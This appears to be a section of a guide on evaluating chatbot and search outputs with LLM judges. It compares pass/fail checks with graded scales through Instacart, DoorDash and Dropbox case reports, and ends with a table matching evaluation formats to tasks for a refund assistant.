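In 2025, Instacart, a grocery delivery company, chose pass/fail criteria over a 1-to-10 scale for the automated judge of its customer support chatbot. Wu writes in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* that true/false answers were more consistent, matched human judgment more closely and required less work on the judge's instructions. The judge also gives a reason for each answer. People rated selected conversations by the same criteria, and the team revised the definitions where those ratings differed from the judge's.

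After Instacart split the verdict into true/false criteria, the judge was nearly perfect on professionalism and over 90% accurate on criteria that required knowledge of Instacart's business. But people disagreed about what counts as concise, and the judge was often stricter than they were. Instacart stopped trying to perfect the conciseness criterion and kept it only to detect large or unexpected changes. Wu gives no figures for the 1-to-10 scale, so outsiders can't tell how much better the true/false criteria worked.

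DoorDash moved from grades to checks after finding problems with its human ratings. The contractors had graded each restaurant as irrelevant, partially relevant, mostly relevant or fully relevant to a search. A model trained on these grades could barely tell good results from bad ones. Staff from several departments examined 35 ratings and judged 19 wrong. Miao and Song don't explain how the team selected the 35. If the team picked cases where the contractors and a language model disagreed, the error rate in ordinary ratings would be lower.

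The company replaced the single grade with questions such as "Does this store offer items under $12?" Miao and Song report that people and automated judges then disagreed much less, but they don't publish the size of the change. As in the earlier comparisons, the questions became more specific and the number of options fell at the same time. Miao and Song mostly blame the vague criteria for the original disagreement.

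The new checks gave some wrong results too. When customers asked for "something new", the system could suggest restaurants they often ordered from, and those suggestions passed because the cuisine matched. Another check required a rating of 4.7 and rejected restaurants rated 4.69, although customers saw 4.69 rounded up to 4.7. A team therefore needs to keep reading outputs after it has written its checks.

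Dropbox kept a 1-to-5 scale. Its staff rate how relevant a document is to a search and briefly explain each score. Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* describes how a language model extends a small set of these human ratings to many more documents. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, measure that model by the squared difference between its scores and people's, so giving a 4 instead of a 5 counts as a much smaller error than giving a 1.

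An automatic search for better instructions reduced a cheaper judge's mean squared error from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 100. If 100 represents the largest possible difference of four points, the typical error fell from about 1.2 points to 0.9. For another judge, the team turned people's explanations into short rules, such as lowering the score of documents more than a year old unless they are clearly still useful. The comments helped to repair the judge directly, without the kind of failure list that Husain and Shankar recommend.

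An average error can hide serious mistakes. A judge that is one point off on every document has the same mean squared error as one that is four points off on one document in 16 and right on the rest. A company using a judge for release decisions would need to count large errors separately.

Dropbox has a good reason to use grades, because a search engine has to rank relevant documents and a single pass/fail label can't rank two that both pass. But DoorDash's search also ranks its results, and the company judges their quality with several checks. The choice may depend more on whether a team can list what makes a result good. A restaurant search splits fairly easily into food, price and speed, while workplace documents are more varied. All three accounts come from people describing their own systems, and none involved the same reviewers using both formats on the same outputs.

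### Matching the format to the job

For the refund assistant, these costs and results suggest the following starting points:

| Job | Format to start with | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on a release | A pass/fail check for every fault that should block it | If nobody can list those faults yet, use the expert's overall verdict with a comment |
| Comparing two versions | 1-to-5 scores on the same prompts | If the difference that matters is one fact, use a check. If the team needs only a winner, consider pairwise comparison |
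| Tracking quality over time | The same checks each time, with a reference set | If nearly everything passes, add an overall score to detect a general decline |
| Finding what to fix | Comments on a varied sample | If new outputs no longer add to the failure list, use checks to count known failures and comment on a smaller fresh sample |
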